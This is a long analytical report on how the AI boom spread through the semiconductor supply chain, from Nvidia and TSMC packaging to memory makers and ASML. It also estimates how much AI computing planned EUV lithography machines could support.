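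Wafer prices stayed low long after chip sales had recovered. SEMI's statistics show that wafer makers' revenue fell from about $12 billion in 2007 to about $7 billion in 2016, although they shipped nearly a quarter more silicon by area. The average price per square inch had fallen by about half. At those prices, wafer makers would have struggled to recover the cost of a new plant, so they mostly kept using the plants they had.

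By 2021 lead times were growing for wafers and other materials, according to Semiconductor Digest, which reported TECHCET's warning that material shortages could limit the whole industry's growth. Chip makers wanted more wafers, but wafer makers would not build new plants just because orders had risen. SUMCO, one of the two largest wafer makers, committed about $2 billion to new plants in Japan that autumn, after customers had signed five-year contracts for the wafers. It planned to begin production in the second half of 2023 and reach full output in 2025.

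The new plants were due to start up during a slump. Wafer shipments fell about 14% in 2023 because chip makers had too many wafers in stock. Under the contracts, customers bore some of the cost of the surplus, which is why SUMCO had insisted on them. With ordinary orders, SUMCO would have borne nearly all of it, as it did after 2008.

The memory and wafer industries both had high fixed costs, similar products and a few large firms, yet memory makers kept building in 2007 while losing money, and wafer makers waited for years after the crisis to expand, even as shipments grew. One reason may be that a newer memory fab makes each unit of memory at a much lower cost, whereas a newer wafer plant makes much the same wafer and adds the cost of an expensive building. A memory maker that stops investing loses its place in the market, while a wafer maker with an old, paid-for plant can remain the cheapest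 supplier.

### Did caution after a bust make the next shortage worse?

Silicon wafers provide the best evidence that it can. Wafer makers' shipments grew for years, but the companies didn't add enough capacity, because prices were low and they remembered the last surplus. When demand rose sharply in 2021, they had little to spare. TECHCET found that other materials makers were also reluctant to expand.

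The evidence from chip makers is weaker. DRAM prices fell in 2005, which led Samsung to move some lines to flash memory, and a DRAM shortage followed in 2006. But Lee blames the shortage just as much on PC makers' forecasts, which would have been too low whatever had happened the year before. Memory makers also cut spending in 2019, shortly before the pandemic, but the worst shortages of 2021 were of older and simpler chips for cars and appliances, which memory fabs don't make.

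Chip makers spent less on machines for a long time after the internet crash. Machine sales in 2013 were a third lower than in 2000, although chip sales were about 50% higher. Chip makers had bought far too many machines in 2000, and the move to larger wafers let each machine produce more chips, so the drop need not reflect lasting caution. There was no general shortage for most of that time, so the lower spending seems to have been roughly enough.

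A shortage can also occur without an earlier bust. If companies build fabs for growth of 7% a year and demand grows 26%, as chip sales did in 2021, capacity will fall short even if those companies have never lost money. Their caution about expanding would then affect how long the shortage lasts more than whether it happens.

The end of the chicken game probably left less spare capacity for the next boom. Lee argued in 2015 that with only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron left, and new companies unable to afford a fab, memory makers would restrain their expansion and the cycle would fade or disappear. Prices had been stable since 2013, and the three survivors were making large profits. The glut of 2023 showed that the cycle had not disappeared, but Lee was probably right that fewer rivals would mean less reckless building. In 2007, a memory maker that hesitated risked losing its place to one of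 many competitors. By the time AI developers began to need much more memory, each maker had only two rivals to worry about, and all three had just been through the same slump.

Not every toolmaker became more cautious. ASML responded to the pandemic by planning for twice its 2022 output, and it kept that plan through the chip glut. The extra capacity looked excessive in 2024, but because ASML had been preparing it since 2022, the company could start using it in 2026 without waiting three or four years for new buildings. A supplier that had expanded only enough to meet 2024 orders would have entered the AI boom with capacity for about 420 machines a year.

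## When did the AI boom reach each part of the chain?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, as the chip industry was entering a slump. Sales of AI chips took off within six months, but ASML's orders did not surge until the last quarter of 2025, about three years after the release.

The table compares four companies over those years, using their own figures. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its 2023 figure covers February 2023 to January 2024. Micron's financial year ends around the start of September.

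| Year | Nvidia's data-centre sales | TSMC's capital spending | Micron's capital spending | ASML's new orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $15 billion | $36 billion | $12 billion | €31 billion |
| 2023 | $48 billion | $30 billion | $7 billion | €20 billion |
| 2024 | $115 billion | $30 billion | $8 billion | €19 billion |
| 2025 | $194 billion | $41 billion | $14 billion | €28 billion |

In 2023 Nvidia's data-centre sales tripled, while TSMC and Micron cut their spending and ASML's orders fell by a third. In 2024 Nvidia's sales more than doubled, but spending at TSMC and Micron and orders at ASML hardly changed.

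### AI chips and the packaging shortage of 2023

Nvidia's data-centre sales jumped from $4.3 billion in the quarter ending April 2023 to $10.3 billion in the next. It needed little new capacity to do this. It ran down its inventory from $5.2 billion in January to $4.3 billion in July, although some of this was chips for video games. TSMC also had idle lines, because its wafer shipments fell from 15.3 million in 2022 to 12.0 million in 2023.

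AI chips are so expensive that a large rise in sales requires few extra wafers. If all of Nvidia's extra $6 billion came from chips that sold for $25,000 each, it sold 240,000 more chips. At 50 good chips per wafer, TSMC would have needed to make 4,800 more wafers in the quarter, or 1,600 a month, which was less than 0.2% of its output.

The rise in demand would have had little effect on TSMC's fabs, but it needed around 30% of the company's packaging capacity. A packaging wafer holds only about 30 of these chips with their memory, so the same 240,000 chips took up about 2,700 packaging wafers a month. Industry estimates put TSMC's total CoWoS capacity in mid-2023 at roughly 8,000 to 10,000 wafers a month.

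TSMC responded quickly. In July 2023 it told investors that it would roughly double its CoWoS capacity, and it announced a new packaging plant in Taiwan costing about NT$90 billion ($2.9 billion). It already had room for more machines because it had opened another plant the month before, which it had started building in 2020. In 2024 it also bought an old display factory from the Taiwanese company Innolux, which saved it the time of constructing a building.

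In September 2023, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the company could meet about 80% of its customers' packaging needs and expected the shortage to ease in about 18 months. Although TSMC expanded quickly, demand grew faster, and its packaging lines were still full in July 2026. By then, TSMC's capacity target was more than 12 times its mid-2023 capacity.

Suppliers got little warning of the AI boom from the cloud companies' total spending. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together spent about $150 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2022 and about the same in 2023. They bought more AI chips partly by buying fewer ordinary servers. Their total spending rose sharply only in 2024.

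### High-bandwidth memory and the memory makers

SK Hynix told investors in October 2023 that it had already sold all the HBM it could make in 2024. It was still losing money and had cut its capital spending by more than half that year, so at first it increased HBM output mainly by converting ordinary DRAM lines. By the end of 2024, HBM made up over 40% of its DRAM revenue.

In April 2024 SK Hynix decided to build a DRAM fab called M15X in Cheongju, South Korea. It planned to spend 5.3 trillion won (about $4 billion) on construction and more than 20 trillion won in total. It had started work on the site in 2022 but stopped during the slump. The cleanroom opened in October 2025, and production was due to follow in 2026. SK Hynix committed to the fab about six months after selling out, so Patel's account, in which memory makers waited for prices to rise and built no new fabs for three or four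 years, is a little too harsh on the company.

The other makers fit Patel's account better. Micron's capital spending did not pass its 2022 level until the year to August 2025. Samsung restarted work on a stalled fab in Pyeongtaek in November 2025 and planned to open it in 2028. ASML (2024) reported in October that memory makers were adding little capacity but were buying machines to convert existing lines to HBM and DDR5, the newest standard type of DRAM. Those purchases were a response to AI, but they mostly changed what the fabs made.

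The AI boom reached ordinary DRAM about a year later. By April 2026 memory makers had sold out for the year and expected shortages to last beyond it, according to ASML (2026). In July ASML expected its sales to memory makers to grow 75% that year, compared with 25% for advanced foundries. Memory makers had cut their buying more than advanced foundries had, so a return to normal buying alone would have produced a large percentage rise.

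### TSMC's fabs

In July 2023, AI processors brought in about 6% of TSMC's revenue, and Wei forecast that their share would reach the low teens within five years. It was close to 15% in 2024. TSMC had changed its definition by then, leaving out ordinary processors and adding a component of HBM, but the change is too small to explain why the share grew so much faster than forecast. The forecast is better evidence that TSMC once underestimated AI demand than anything the company published in 2026.

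TSMC's spending followed the old forecast for about 18 months. Its budget fell in 2023, stayed down in 2024, and did not rise until January 2025, when it planned to spend $38 billion to $42 billion that year. It then raised its 2026 budget twice, to between $60 billion and $64 billion.

Even so, TSMC as a whole had enough capacity for most of this time. Its shipments didn't return to their 2022 level until 2025, when they rose to about 15 million wafers from 12.9 million in 2024. Its newest lines filled up well before then, while older ones were partly idle. TSMC could convert some of the older equipment, but a fab can't print 3nm chips without enough EUV machines.

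### ASML's orders and forecasts

Little of the boom had reached ASML by the third quarter of 2024, when it received the €2.6 billion in orders that sent its shares down 16%. ASML said AI demand was strong but other markets were recovering more slowly than expected. It also cut its forecast for low-NA EUV machines in 2025 to fewer than 50, although in 2022 it had planned capacity for 90.

One quarter proves little, because ASML's orders vary widely from quarter to quarter. The company also received €2.6 billion of orders in the third quarter of 2023, then €9.2 billion in the next. Annual orders were steadier and showed no sign of a surge, at about €21 billion in the year to September 2024 and €22 billion in the year to September 2025.

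ASML still had a backlog of more than €36 billion in October 2024, which was over a year's sales. A chip maker that had ordered heavily in 2021 and 2022 could therefore meet the first AI demand with those machines as they arrived, instead of ordering more. This probably kept ASML's new orders low for some time after its customers began expanding.

The table follows ASML's forecasts from that point. ASML stopped publishing quarterly orders in 2026.

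| Date of report | Orders in the quarter | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | €2.6 billion | Sales of €30–35 billion in 2025, cut from €30–40 billion |
| July 2025 | €5.5 billion | Growth in 2026 uncertain |
| October 2025 | €5.4 billion | Sales in 2026 no lower than in 2025 |
| January 2026 | €13.2 billion | Sales of €34–39 billion in 2026 |
| April 2026 | Not published | Sales of €36–40 billion, with at least 60 low-NA EUV machines |
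| July 2026 | Not published | Sales of €43–45 billion, with about 65 low-NA EUV machines |
| October 2026 | Not published | Sales of €44–45 billion |

In July 2025, ASML (2025) said it was still preparing for growth in 2026 but "cannot confirm it at this stage". It described AI customers as strong and attributed its doubt to the economy and geopolitics. The Edge Singapore reported that the shares fell 11%. IO+'s *Growth in 2026 uncertain for ASML* reported that unpredictable trade measures were making it hard for chip companies to plan large investments.

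The same article reports that ASML advised its suppliers to get no more than 20% to 30% of their business from any one customer, so that they could absorb swings in demand. Zeiss SMT sells about 85% of its output to ASML, so it could hardly follow this advice.

By October 2025 ASML was more confident. ASML (2025) said that AI investment was spreading to more makers of advanced processors and DRAM, and its EUV orders rose to €3.6 billion, the most in seven quarters. An analyst asked whether the recent announcements about AI data centres had turned into orders for 2026. ASML's reply illustrates the signal delay. The company said that this takes time and that most of the effect would come in later years, according to the summary in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025).

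The orders then came sooner than this answer implied. ASML received €13.2 billion of orders in the last quarter of 2025, including €7.4 billion for EUV machines. The total was nearly as much as in the previous three quarters combined. ASML told investors in January 2026 that customers had become more positive "over the past couple of months", mainly because they now thought AI demand would last. AI chips had already been selling fast for two and a half years.

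ASML's forecasts kept falling behind its orders. In January it still expected sales of €44 billion to €60 billion in 2030. By October it expected to reach the bottom of that range in 2026.

### How fast ASML could raise its output

ASML's output rose slowly at first. It sold 153 new lithography machines in the first half of 2026, 9% more than a year earlier, and its revenue from machines rose 13%. ASML expected most of the increase to come at the end of the year, forecasting total sales of €14.2 billion to €15.2 billion for the last quarter, compared with €8.8 billion in the first.

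ASML caused some of the slow start itself. During 2025 it had expected much lower demand for immersion machines, so it began 2026 making too few and had to speed up again. The mistake probably came from its forecast of a steep drop in sales to China, where fabs buy many of these machines. By July it expected to ship about 130 in 2026, roughly as many as in 2025.

ASML had been more careful with EUV. In October 2024, it was still building up its stock of parts and unfinished EUV machines, even though orders were low. This was expensive because customers pay deposits when they order, so ASML had few deposits to help fund the stock. The stock may have helped ASML plan for about 65 low-NA machines in 2026, up from the fewer than 50 it had expected in 2025.

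In April 2026 ASML thought it could make at least 80 low-NA machines in 2027 if demand supported it. In July this became a plan. ASML (2026) announced that it would add 30% to its capacity for 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028, for both low-NA EUV and immersion machines:

| Type of machine | 2026 | 2027 (planned) | 2028 (under investigation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-NA EUV | about 65 | about 85 | about 110 |
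| Immersion DUV | about 130 | about 170 | about 220 |

ASML (2026) reported that it had already received almost all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and many for 2028. Hsiao (2026) reported in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* that the company was also preparing to raise prices despite resistance from TSMC. ASML's sales in euros may therefore grow faster than the number of machines it sells.

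Three months later, in October, Fouquet said that the supply planned for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers", according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). ASML was looking for ways to add capacity, especially from 2028. Its customers generally expected the shortage to last until at least 2028, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026).

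The size of the shortfall is unknown, and customers' forecasts are a poor guide to it. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, notes that the forecasts can still change before ASML delivers the machines, and that interest in ordering for 2029 or 2030 is not a sale. Buyers also have more reason to exaggerate their needs when they have just heard that there won't be enough machines. The orders for 2027 are firmer evidence. They filled nearly all of that year's EUV capacity, which was planned to be 30% higher than in 2026.

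### The Eindhoven campus

ASML can make the planned additions for 2027 and 2028 in its existing cleanrooms. For growth after that, it is building a second industrial campus near Eindhoven airport.

ASML's Eindhoven expansion began before the AI orders arrived. ASML signed a letter of intent with the city in April 2024, according to Briefly's *ASML to build large new campus in Eindhoven*. Sterling's *ASML breaks ground on new manufacturing facilities in major expansion* reports that ASML also threatened that year to put new production abroad unless the Dutch authorities provided building permits, better roads and electrical connections. ASML first expected to finish around 2030, but a later draft plan moved the date up to 2028, according to HotHardware's *ASML Might Be Speeding Up The Clock On Its Eindhoven Expansion Plans*.

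The city council approved the zoning changes in March 2026 by 35 votes to 6. Three of the nine landowners had not agreed to sell, and the city planned to force the sales through the courts, according to Techzine's *ASML to build large new campus in Eindhoven*. The province also granted an exceptional permit for the project's nitrogen emissions. *ASML's BIC expansion gets the final green light* (Roos, 2026) reports that ASML hoped at the time to move in the first 5,000 employees by early 2028.

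Construction of the campus started on 8 September 2026, 29 months after the letter of intent. ASML (2026) now expects to complete the first phase in 2029, with room for at least 3,000 people. Most of them will move from other ASML sites, so the campus will add less capacity at first than its size suggests. Some of the added capacity should come from a new "flow factory", in which work moves through the building in a steady sequence, as in a car plant.

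Construction may take more than half of the time between the letter and the planned opening, but the permits and land took 29 months. ASML committed early enough that this did not delay its output in 2026. If it had waited for the record orders of late 2025 and then needed the same 29 months, it could not have started building until the spring of 2028.

### Was ASML typical?

Lam Research, whose machines etch wafers and add films to them, recovered sooner. Its quarterly revenue fell to a low of $3.2 billion in mid-2023, then rose every quarter, and in the third quarter of 2025 it passed its previous peak of $5.3 billion. HBM helped, because memory makers need Lam's machines to make the vertical connections through a stack of chips. But Chinese fabs accounted for much of the early recovery, so Lam's sales do not show when AI demand reached it.

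Applied Materials went through nearly the same reversal as ASML. In August 2025 it forecast lower sales for the next quarter, citing Chinese customers that already had enough machines and uneven orders from makers of advanced chips. In February 2026 it expected machine sales to grow more than 20% that year. The two large toolmakers sell different products and have customers all over the world, but both lost confidence in the same summer and regained it within about six months, which suggests that the cause lay with the chip makers and the trade disputes.

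In January 2026, Lam said that a lack of cleanroom space was limiting how many machines its customers could take. Memory makers had built few new fabs, and new buildings were taking longer than new machines. By July, lead times had lengthened at all five of the largest toolmakers, so machines had become scarce as well as cleanrooms.

### Other reasons for the slow start

Chip makers did not need more machines for part of the three years between ChatGPT's release and ASML's surge, so the gap overstates how long demand for more machines took to reach ASML.

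**Weak demand for phones, PCs and cars** could easily hide even a doubling of AI demand when AI processors made up 6% of TSMC's revenue. Suppose a foundry sells 100 units, six of them for AI. If AI demand doubles to 12 while other demand falls 10%, from 94 to about 85, the foundry sells only 97 units and needs fewer machines. This roughly describes TSMC in 2023. In October 2024, ASML gave the slow recovery outside AI as a reason for its low orders, and it had no obvious motive to play down AI at the time.

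ASML also blamed what it called competitive issues in the foundry business, which had led some customers to delay fabs. It named no companies, but Intel had postponed its planned German fab by two years the month before, and Samsung was short of customers for its most advanced lines. The AI boom could therefore have increased TSMC's orders without increasing ASML's total, if TSMC's rivals cut their orders by as much. This explanation is less convincing by October 2025, when ASML said that AI investment had spread to more customers.

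Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so Chinese fabs bought DUV machines. These purchases kept ASML's total sales up in 2023 and 2024, masking weak demand elsewhere. They did not use up capacity that AI needed, because ASML had capacity to spare in 2024. The expected decline in Chinese demand did more harm, because it led ASML to prepare for fewer immersion machines than its customers wanted. Chinese demand then turned out stronger than ASML had forecast. In both January and July, ASML expected China to account for about 20% of its 2026 sales, but its forecast for total sales rose between those months, raising the expected amount from China from about €7.3 billion to €8.8 billion.

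Chip makers increased AI-chip output before anyone ordered a new machine, by moving capacity from other products and upgrading machines they already had. Memory makers switched lines to HBM, and TSMC converted 5nm machines to 3nm work. ASML called upgrades the easiest and fastest way to get more output, and many are software that takes little time to install. ASML's revenue from service and upgrades was €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 68% more than a year earlier.

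Weak demand elsewhere is the best explanation for 2023, when TSMC's total output fell by more than a fifth. It explains much less after 2024, when TSMC could no longer meet AI customers' demand for advanced chips. From then on, the more likely causes are chip makers' doubts about how long the boom would last, the trade disputes of 2025 and machines already on order.

### How long each delay lasted

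For each tier, the next table gives the first clear sign of the boom, the first large commitment to new capacity and the first output from that capacity. The times in brackets are the signal delay, measured from ChatGPT's release, the decision delay and the building delay. Nvidia is left out because it owns no fabs and its sales rose so quickly that the delays can't be separated.

| Tier | First sign (signal delay) | First large commitment (decision delay) | First new output (building delay) |
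|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's packaging | May 2023 (6 months) | July 2023 (2 months) | 2024 (6 to 17 months) |
| SK Hynix's HBM | October 2023 (11 months) | April 2024 (6 months) | 2026 (about 2 years) |
| TSMC's fabs | Early 2024 (about 14 months) | January 2025 (about 12 months) | 2026 or 2027 (1 to 3 years) |
| ASML | Last quarter of 2025 (about 3 years) | July 2026 (about 8 months) | 2027 (6 to 17 months) |

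The dates are rough. Companies usually decide some time before they make an announcement, so the actual decision delays were probably shorter than those given here. The first signs are only the first that outsiders could see. Before its HBM sold out, SK Hynix must have known that it was selling well, and TSMC's directors knew in 2023 that AI orders were growing. ASML increased its output in 2026 using its existing plant, so its customers got some extra machines before 2027.

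ASML's signal delay of about 36 months can be divided further by following the boom through TSMC:

- For about 6 months, AI-chip orders had not yet jumped.
- For about 8 months, TSMC met the new orders with spare capacity, apart from packaging.
- For about 12 months, TSMC was short of capacity for AI customers but had not raised its budget.
- For about 10 months, TSMC had a larger budget but ASML's orders had not surged.

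Only the 12 months in which TSMC held its budget down, a third of the total, were clearly a delay in deciding to spend. The last 10 months are harder to interpret because TSMC may have spent the money on buildings and other equipment first, or taken delivery of lithography machines it had ordered earlier. Memory makers also placed many of the orders at the end of 2025, and they had their own reasons for waiting.

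Counting from early 2024, when TSMC ran short of capacity, the signal took a little under two years to reach ASML. That is still much slower than in the pandemic, when chip sales began to rise sharply in the summer of 2020 and ASML's orders more than doubled the following year. The pandemic raised demand for nearly every kind of chip at once, so most kinds of fab filled up together. AI demand began in a small part of the market, while the rest of the industry still had idle capacity from the last boom.

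Before the AI boom began, Zeiss SMT had already committed to the plants it was finishing in 2026, so it doesn't fit the table. ASML's plan for 2027 gave Zeiss at most 17 months' notice of the need for 30% more low-NA optics, which is too little time to build another plant.

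## How much AI computing can the planned lithography machines support?

Patel predicts that EUV machines will become the tightest limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. The prediction is based on a March 2026 estimate of how many machines are needed to make a gigawatt of AI chips, enough to fill a data centre that draws a billion watts.

How much computing a gigawatt of AI chips provides depends on how efficiently the chips use electricity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's AI computing at about 11.5% measured in gigawatts but only about 5% measured in processing power, because its chips use more electricity for the same work. Even if the supply of machines capped the number of gigawatts, chip designers could still get more computing out of each gigawatt.

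### Machines per gigawatt

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3nm wafers, 6,000 5nm wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. EUV machines print the finest 20 of the roughly 70 layers on a 3nm wafer. Each exposure prints one layer across a whole wafer, so the 3nm wafers need about 1.1 million EUV exposures. Patel estimates a total of about 2 million including the 5nm and DRAM wafers, which implies about five exposures per DRAM wafer.

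He assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 591,000 exposures a year

2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 ≈ 3.4 machines per gigawatt a year

Patel rounds this up to 3.5. He expects chip makers to have about 700 EUV machines by the end of the decade, which could make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. The machines needed to make one gigawatt of chips a year cost about $1.2 billion and can make another gigawatt the next year, while the finished one-gigawatt data centre costs roughly $50 billion.

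Patel's limit of 200 gigawatts a year is more than six times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the start of 2026, which Europe 2031 estimates at about 30 gigawatts. Bain (2025) estimated that the world's total computing needs could reach 200 gigawatts by 2030. At Patel's limit, fabs could supply that much in a single year.

The limit looks low only compared with what AI developers say they want. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants 52 gigawatts a year by 2030, which would take about 176 machines, or a quarter of the total. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google each need about as much, and Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year in space by 2028 or 2029. Together, the four would need about 256 gigawatts a year.

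### How many machines will there be?

Patel said that even if ASML expanded very aggressively, it would make only slightly more than 100 EUV machines a year by 2030. Four months later, ASML was already investigating making 110 in 2028.

The table shows how much this changes the number of machines in use. It starts from 275 at the beginning of 2026, the middle of Patel's range of 250 to 300, and assumes chip makers retire none. ASML has published no figures for 2029 or 2030, so the last two columns show what would happen if its output stayed at 110 a year or kept growing by 30%.

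| End of year | Patel's forecast | ASML's plan, then 110 a year | ASML's plan, then 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 345 | 340 | 340 |
| 2027 | 425 | 425 | 425 |
| 2028 | 510 | 535 | 535 |
| 2029 | 605 | 645 | 680 |
| 2030 | 705 | 755 | 865 |

Patel seems to have been too pessimistic about ASML, but this hardly affects his result. Reaching 110 machines two years early adds about 7% to the total in 2030, because most of the machines in use that year will have been delivered earlier.

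A bigger problem is that Patel counts every machine delivered by the end of 2030. In the schedule worked out earlier, a new fab ships its first chips 14 months after its machines arrive, so chips shipped in the middle of 2030 would come from machines delivered by the spring of 2029. Under its plan, ASML would have delivered about 570 machines by then, enough for 170 gigawatts a year. A machine added to a fab that is already running could start sooner.

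### How fast does a machine print?

The estimate depends more on the speed of the machines than on their exact number. At 150 wafers an hour instead of 75, a gigawatt would take 1.7 machines, and 700 machines could make about 410 gigawatts a year. Patel said he was ignoring improvements in speed to keep the calculation simple.

His 75 wafers an hour is about a third of the 230 given in Live in the Future's *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year*. Part of the gap comes from the dose, the amount of light that the coating on the wafer needs. Toolmakers quote a machine's speed for a particular dose, and a layer that needs more light takes longer to print.

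At 230 wafers an hour, each wafer takes about 16 seconds. Suppose the machine spends six of those seconds moving and aligning the wafer and ten exposing it. Doubling the dose would add ten seconds and cut the speed to about 138 wafers an hour. The dose would have to more than quadruple to cut the speed to 75 wafers an hour.

The dose is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. Repairs and maintenance don't explain the rest, because Patel allows for downtime separately. But 230 is too high for an average, since the oldest machines are about ten years old and much slower. Machines also print test wafers and sometimes sit idle because another step in the fab is late. An average of 75 may be reasonable for the machines in use in early 2026, but is probably too low for 2030, when most machines will be newer.

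In Webull's transcript of the July 2026 earnings call, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that shipping 30% more EUV machines in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 shipments. The average machine shipped in 2027 would therefore print about 12% more wafers than the average one shipped in 2026. ASML is dropping its slowest current model, partly because it has nearly used up the optics that Zeiss made for that model.

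The 45% applies only to the capacity that ASML ships each year. If 340 machines are in use at the end of 2026, another 85 that are 12% faster would raise total capacity by about 28%.

Chip makers can also upgrade the machines they already have. If upgrades made 275 machines 20% faster, they would add as much capacity as 55 new machines, nearly as many as ASML expected to ship in 2026. ASML doesn't say how much capacity its upgrades add on average, but Fouquet said in October that they were providing "significant wafer capacity", according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). An upgrade helps only if the rest of the fab can keep up, as Nordqvist points out. If the etching machines are already running at capacity, faster lithography just leaves more wafers waiting to be etched.

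Chipmakers will use some of the extra speed to print more layers. ASML says newer processors need more lithography, and memory makers are replacing several DUV exposures with one EUV exposure because it costs less. If the chips for a gigawatt needed 2.5 million exposures instead of 2 million, making them would take 4.2 machines at Patel's speed. Machines would have to run 25% faster to keep the number of machines at 3.4.

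### More machines from the same cleanrooms

Faster assembly frees cleanroom space at ASML, because each machine occupies a bay only while workers build and test it. If ASML had 28 bays and each machine occupied one for 22 weeks, it could finish about 66 machines a year, close to its plan for 2026. At the planned 15 or 16 weeks, the same bays could produce about 94.

That would be more than enough for the 85 machines planned for 2027, but not for 110 in 2028. To reach 110, ASML would have to finish each machine in about 13 weeks or fit more bays into the same space.

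Dassen described the 2027 figure of 85 machines as the balance between what customers wanted and what ASML was asking of itself and its suppliers. He said that if customers wanted considerably more, ASML would see what else it could do. The figure was therefore not a physical maximum when ASML announced it, although the supply of optics still set a limit.

### Taking capacity from phones and PCs

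Not all EUV machines make AI chips, as Patel acknowledges. The next table shows how many gigawatts of AI chips 700 machines could make in a year, depending on their speed and the share of their time spent on AI chips.

| Share used for AI | 75 wafers an hour | 100 wafers an hour | 150 wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52 | 69 | 104 |
| 50% | 104 | 138 | 207 |
| 75% | 155 | 207 | 311 |
| 100% | 207 | 276 | 414 |

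Until recently, AI companies used a fairly small share of advanced processor capacity. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 11% of the world's leading-edge processor wafers for AI chips in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026) cites a report by the energy-data company Enverus estimating that AI took 20% to 25% of EUV exposures in 2025. The Enverus figure may be higher because it also includes exposures for memory.

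Patel says no more capacity can be shifted from phones and PCs to AI, since Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. For processors, this is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures. If 89% of leading-edge wafers went to other uses in 2025, AI companies could still gain a lot of capacity by outbidding other buyers, which Epoch AI expected to be easier than waiting for new fabs.

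However, some of the other 89% goes into ordinary processors and networking chips that AI data centres also need. TSMC also prefers steadier customers, and it can't make every chip on every line. Patel says TSMC's 2nm process was suitable only for phone chips in early 2026. But as Apple moves its phone chips to 2nm, it frees room on the 3nm lines for AI chips.

Memory offers less room because the four designers already used nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. Any further increase has to come from new capacity or from ordinary DRAM. HBM needs about four times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory, according to Longport's account of the Patel interview. The wafers used for the 288 gigabytes of HBM in Nvidia's B300 chip could instead supply about 1,152 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 144 phones with eight gigabytes each.

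### Using older processes

Fabs can make 7nm chips without EUV machines by using several DUV exposures to print each of the finest layers. Patel's interviewer suggested that AI companies could return to these older lines if EUV machines ran short. Nvidia's A100, a 7nm chip, can do 312 trillion calculations a second at 16-bit precision. The much newer B100 does just over three times as many, and some of that gain comes from better design. The interviewer thought 7nm wafers might add 50 or 100 gigawatts.

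Patel replied that calculations per second understate the difference between older and newer chips. A large AI model runs on many chips at once, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, spread one of its models across 160. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. Older chips each have less computing power, so more of the data has to travel over the slower links. Patel says Nvidia's Blackwell chips can run some models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, Hopper, at a typical response speed.

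That comparison partly undermines his argument. Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing, as Patel says, so the 20-fold gain came from design, packaging and networking. Patel accepts that a new 7nm chip could use some of those improvements too, but says others would not carry over. He thinks AI companies might turn to 7nm if they were desperate enough for computing, although the chips would cost more to run and use more power.

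Memory makers could also go back to using several DUV exposures instead of one EUV exposure. Doing this for every layer would cut the number of EUV machines needed per gigawatt from 3.4 to about two. But it would require many more immersion machines, which ASML can't supply fast enough either.

### What could run short first?

Even if ASML delivers 700 machines, chip makers will need factories to put them in. By Patel's figures, 200 gigawatts a year would take 11 million 3nm wafers, or about 917,000 a month. TSMC's 2026 target was 165,000 a month, enough for 36 gigawatts a year if all of them were used for Rubin processors. The 200 gigawatts would also take 2.8 million DRAM wafers a month. Patel says no company yet makes a million wafers a month with any one process.

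Fabs and memory are therefore likely to run short before EUV machines do. Epoch AI found that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by HBM, which it expected to remain scarce through 2027. It expected advanced processor capacity to become a more serious problem over the next few years as AI chips moved to 3nm. According to Longport, Patel thinks that cleanrooms are the biggest limit on chip making in 2026 and 2027, and that machines may become the biggest limit later.

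ASML's warning that it can't fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028 suggests that machines could become a limit sooner than Patel expected. Memory makers can be short of space until their new buildings are ready, while a foundry with an empty hall is short of machines. Power could also hold up data centres. Patel doesn't expect it to, but the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* lists both energy equipment and chip manufacturing among the bottlenecks that need more investment.

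Forecasts of how much computing will be built are far below 200 gigawatts a year. Enverus expects 25 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35, using about 30% of EUV exposures. If AI chips took every exposure, the same ratio would give about 83 gigawatts, less than half of Patel's limit. Enverus must therefore assume fewer machines, slower ones or more exposures per gigawatt. Its forecast looks low, because Patel expected data centres in the United States alone to add roughly 20 gigawatts in 2026.

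Europe 2031 is more optimistic, forecasting about 370 gigawatts of AI computing in total by 2031, with growth slowing to 25% a year by then. That implies an increase of about 75 gigawatts in the final year, which would take about 250 machines at the machine speed Patel assumes. The forecast uses Patel's estimate of 700 machines, so it isn't an independent check on his number. For the forecast to hold, AI would have to take about 40% of all EUV capacity from 2026 to 2031, well above its share in 2025.

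## What can shorten the delay, and who bears the risk?

Most ways of shortening the delay get suppliers to commit money sooner by moving some of the risk of an idle factory onto customers, shareholders or taxpayers.

| Remedy | Delay it shortens | Who loses if demand falls |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that customers can't cancel | Signal and decision | Customers |
| Deposits | Decision | Customers up to the deposit, then the supplier |
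| Long-term agreements | Signal and decision | Customers up to their minimum purchases, then the supplier |
| Customers paying for a supplier's plant | Decision | Customers |
| Customers buying shares in a supplier | Decision | Customers and the other shareholders |
| Subsidies | Decision | Taxpayers and the supplier |
| Building ahead of orders | Signal and decision, because building starts before the orders arrive | The supplier |

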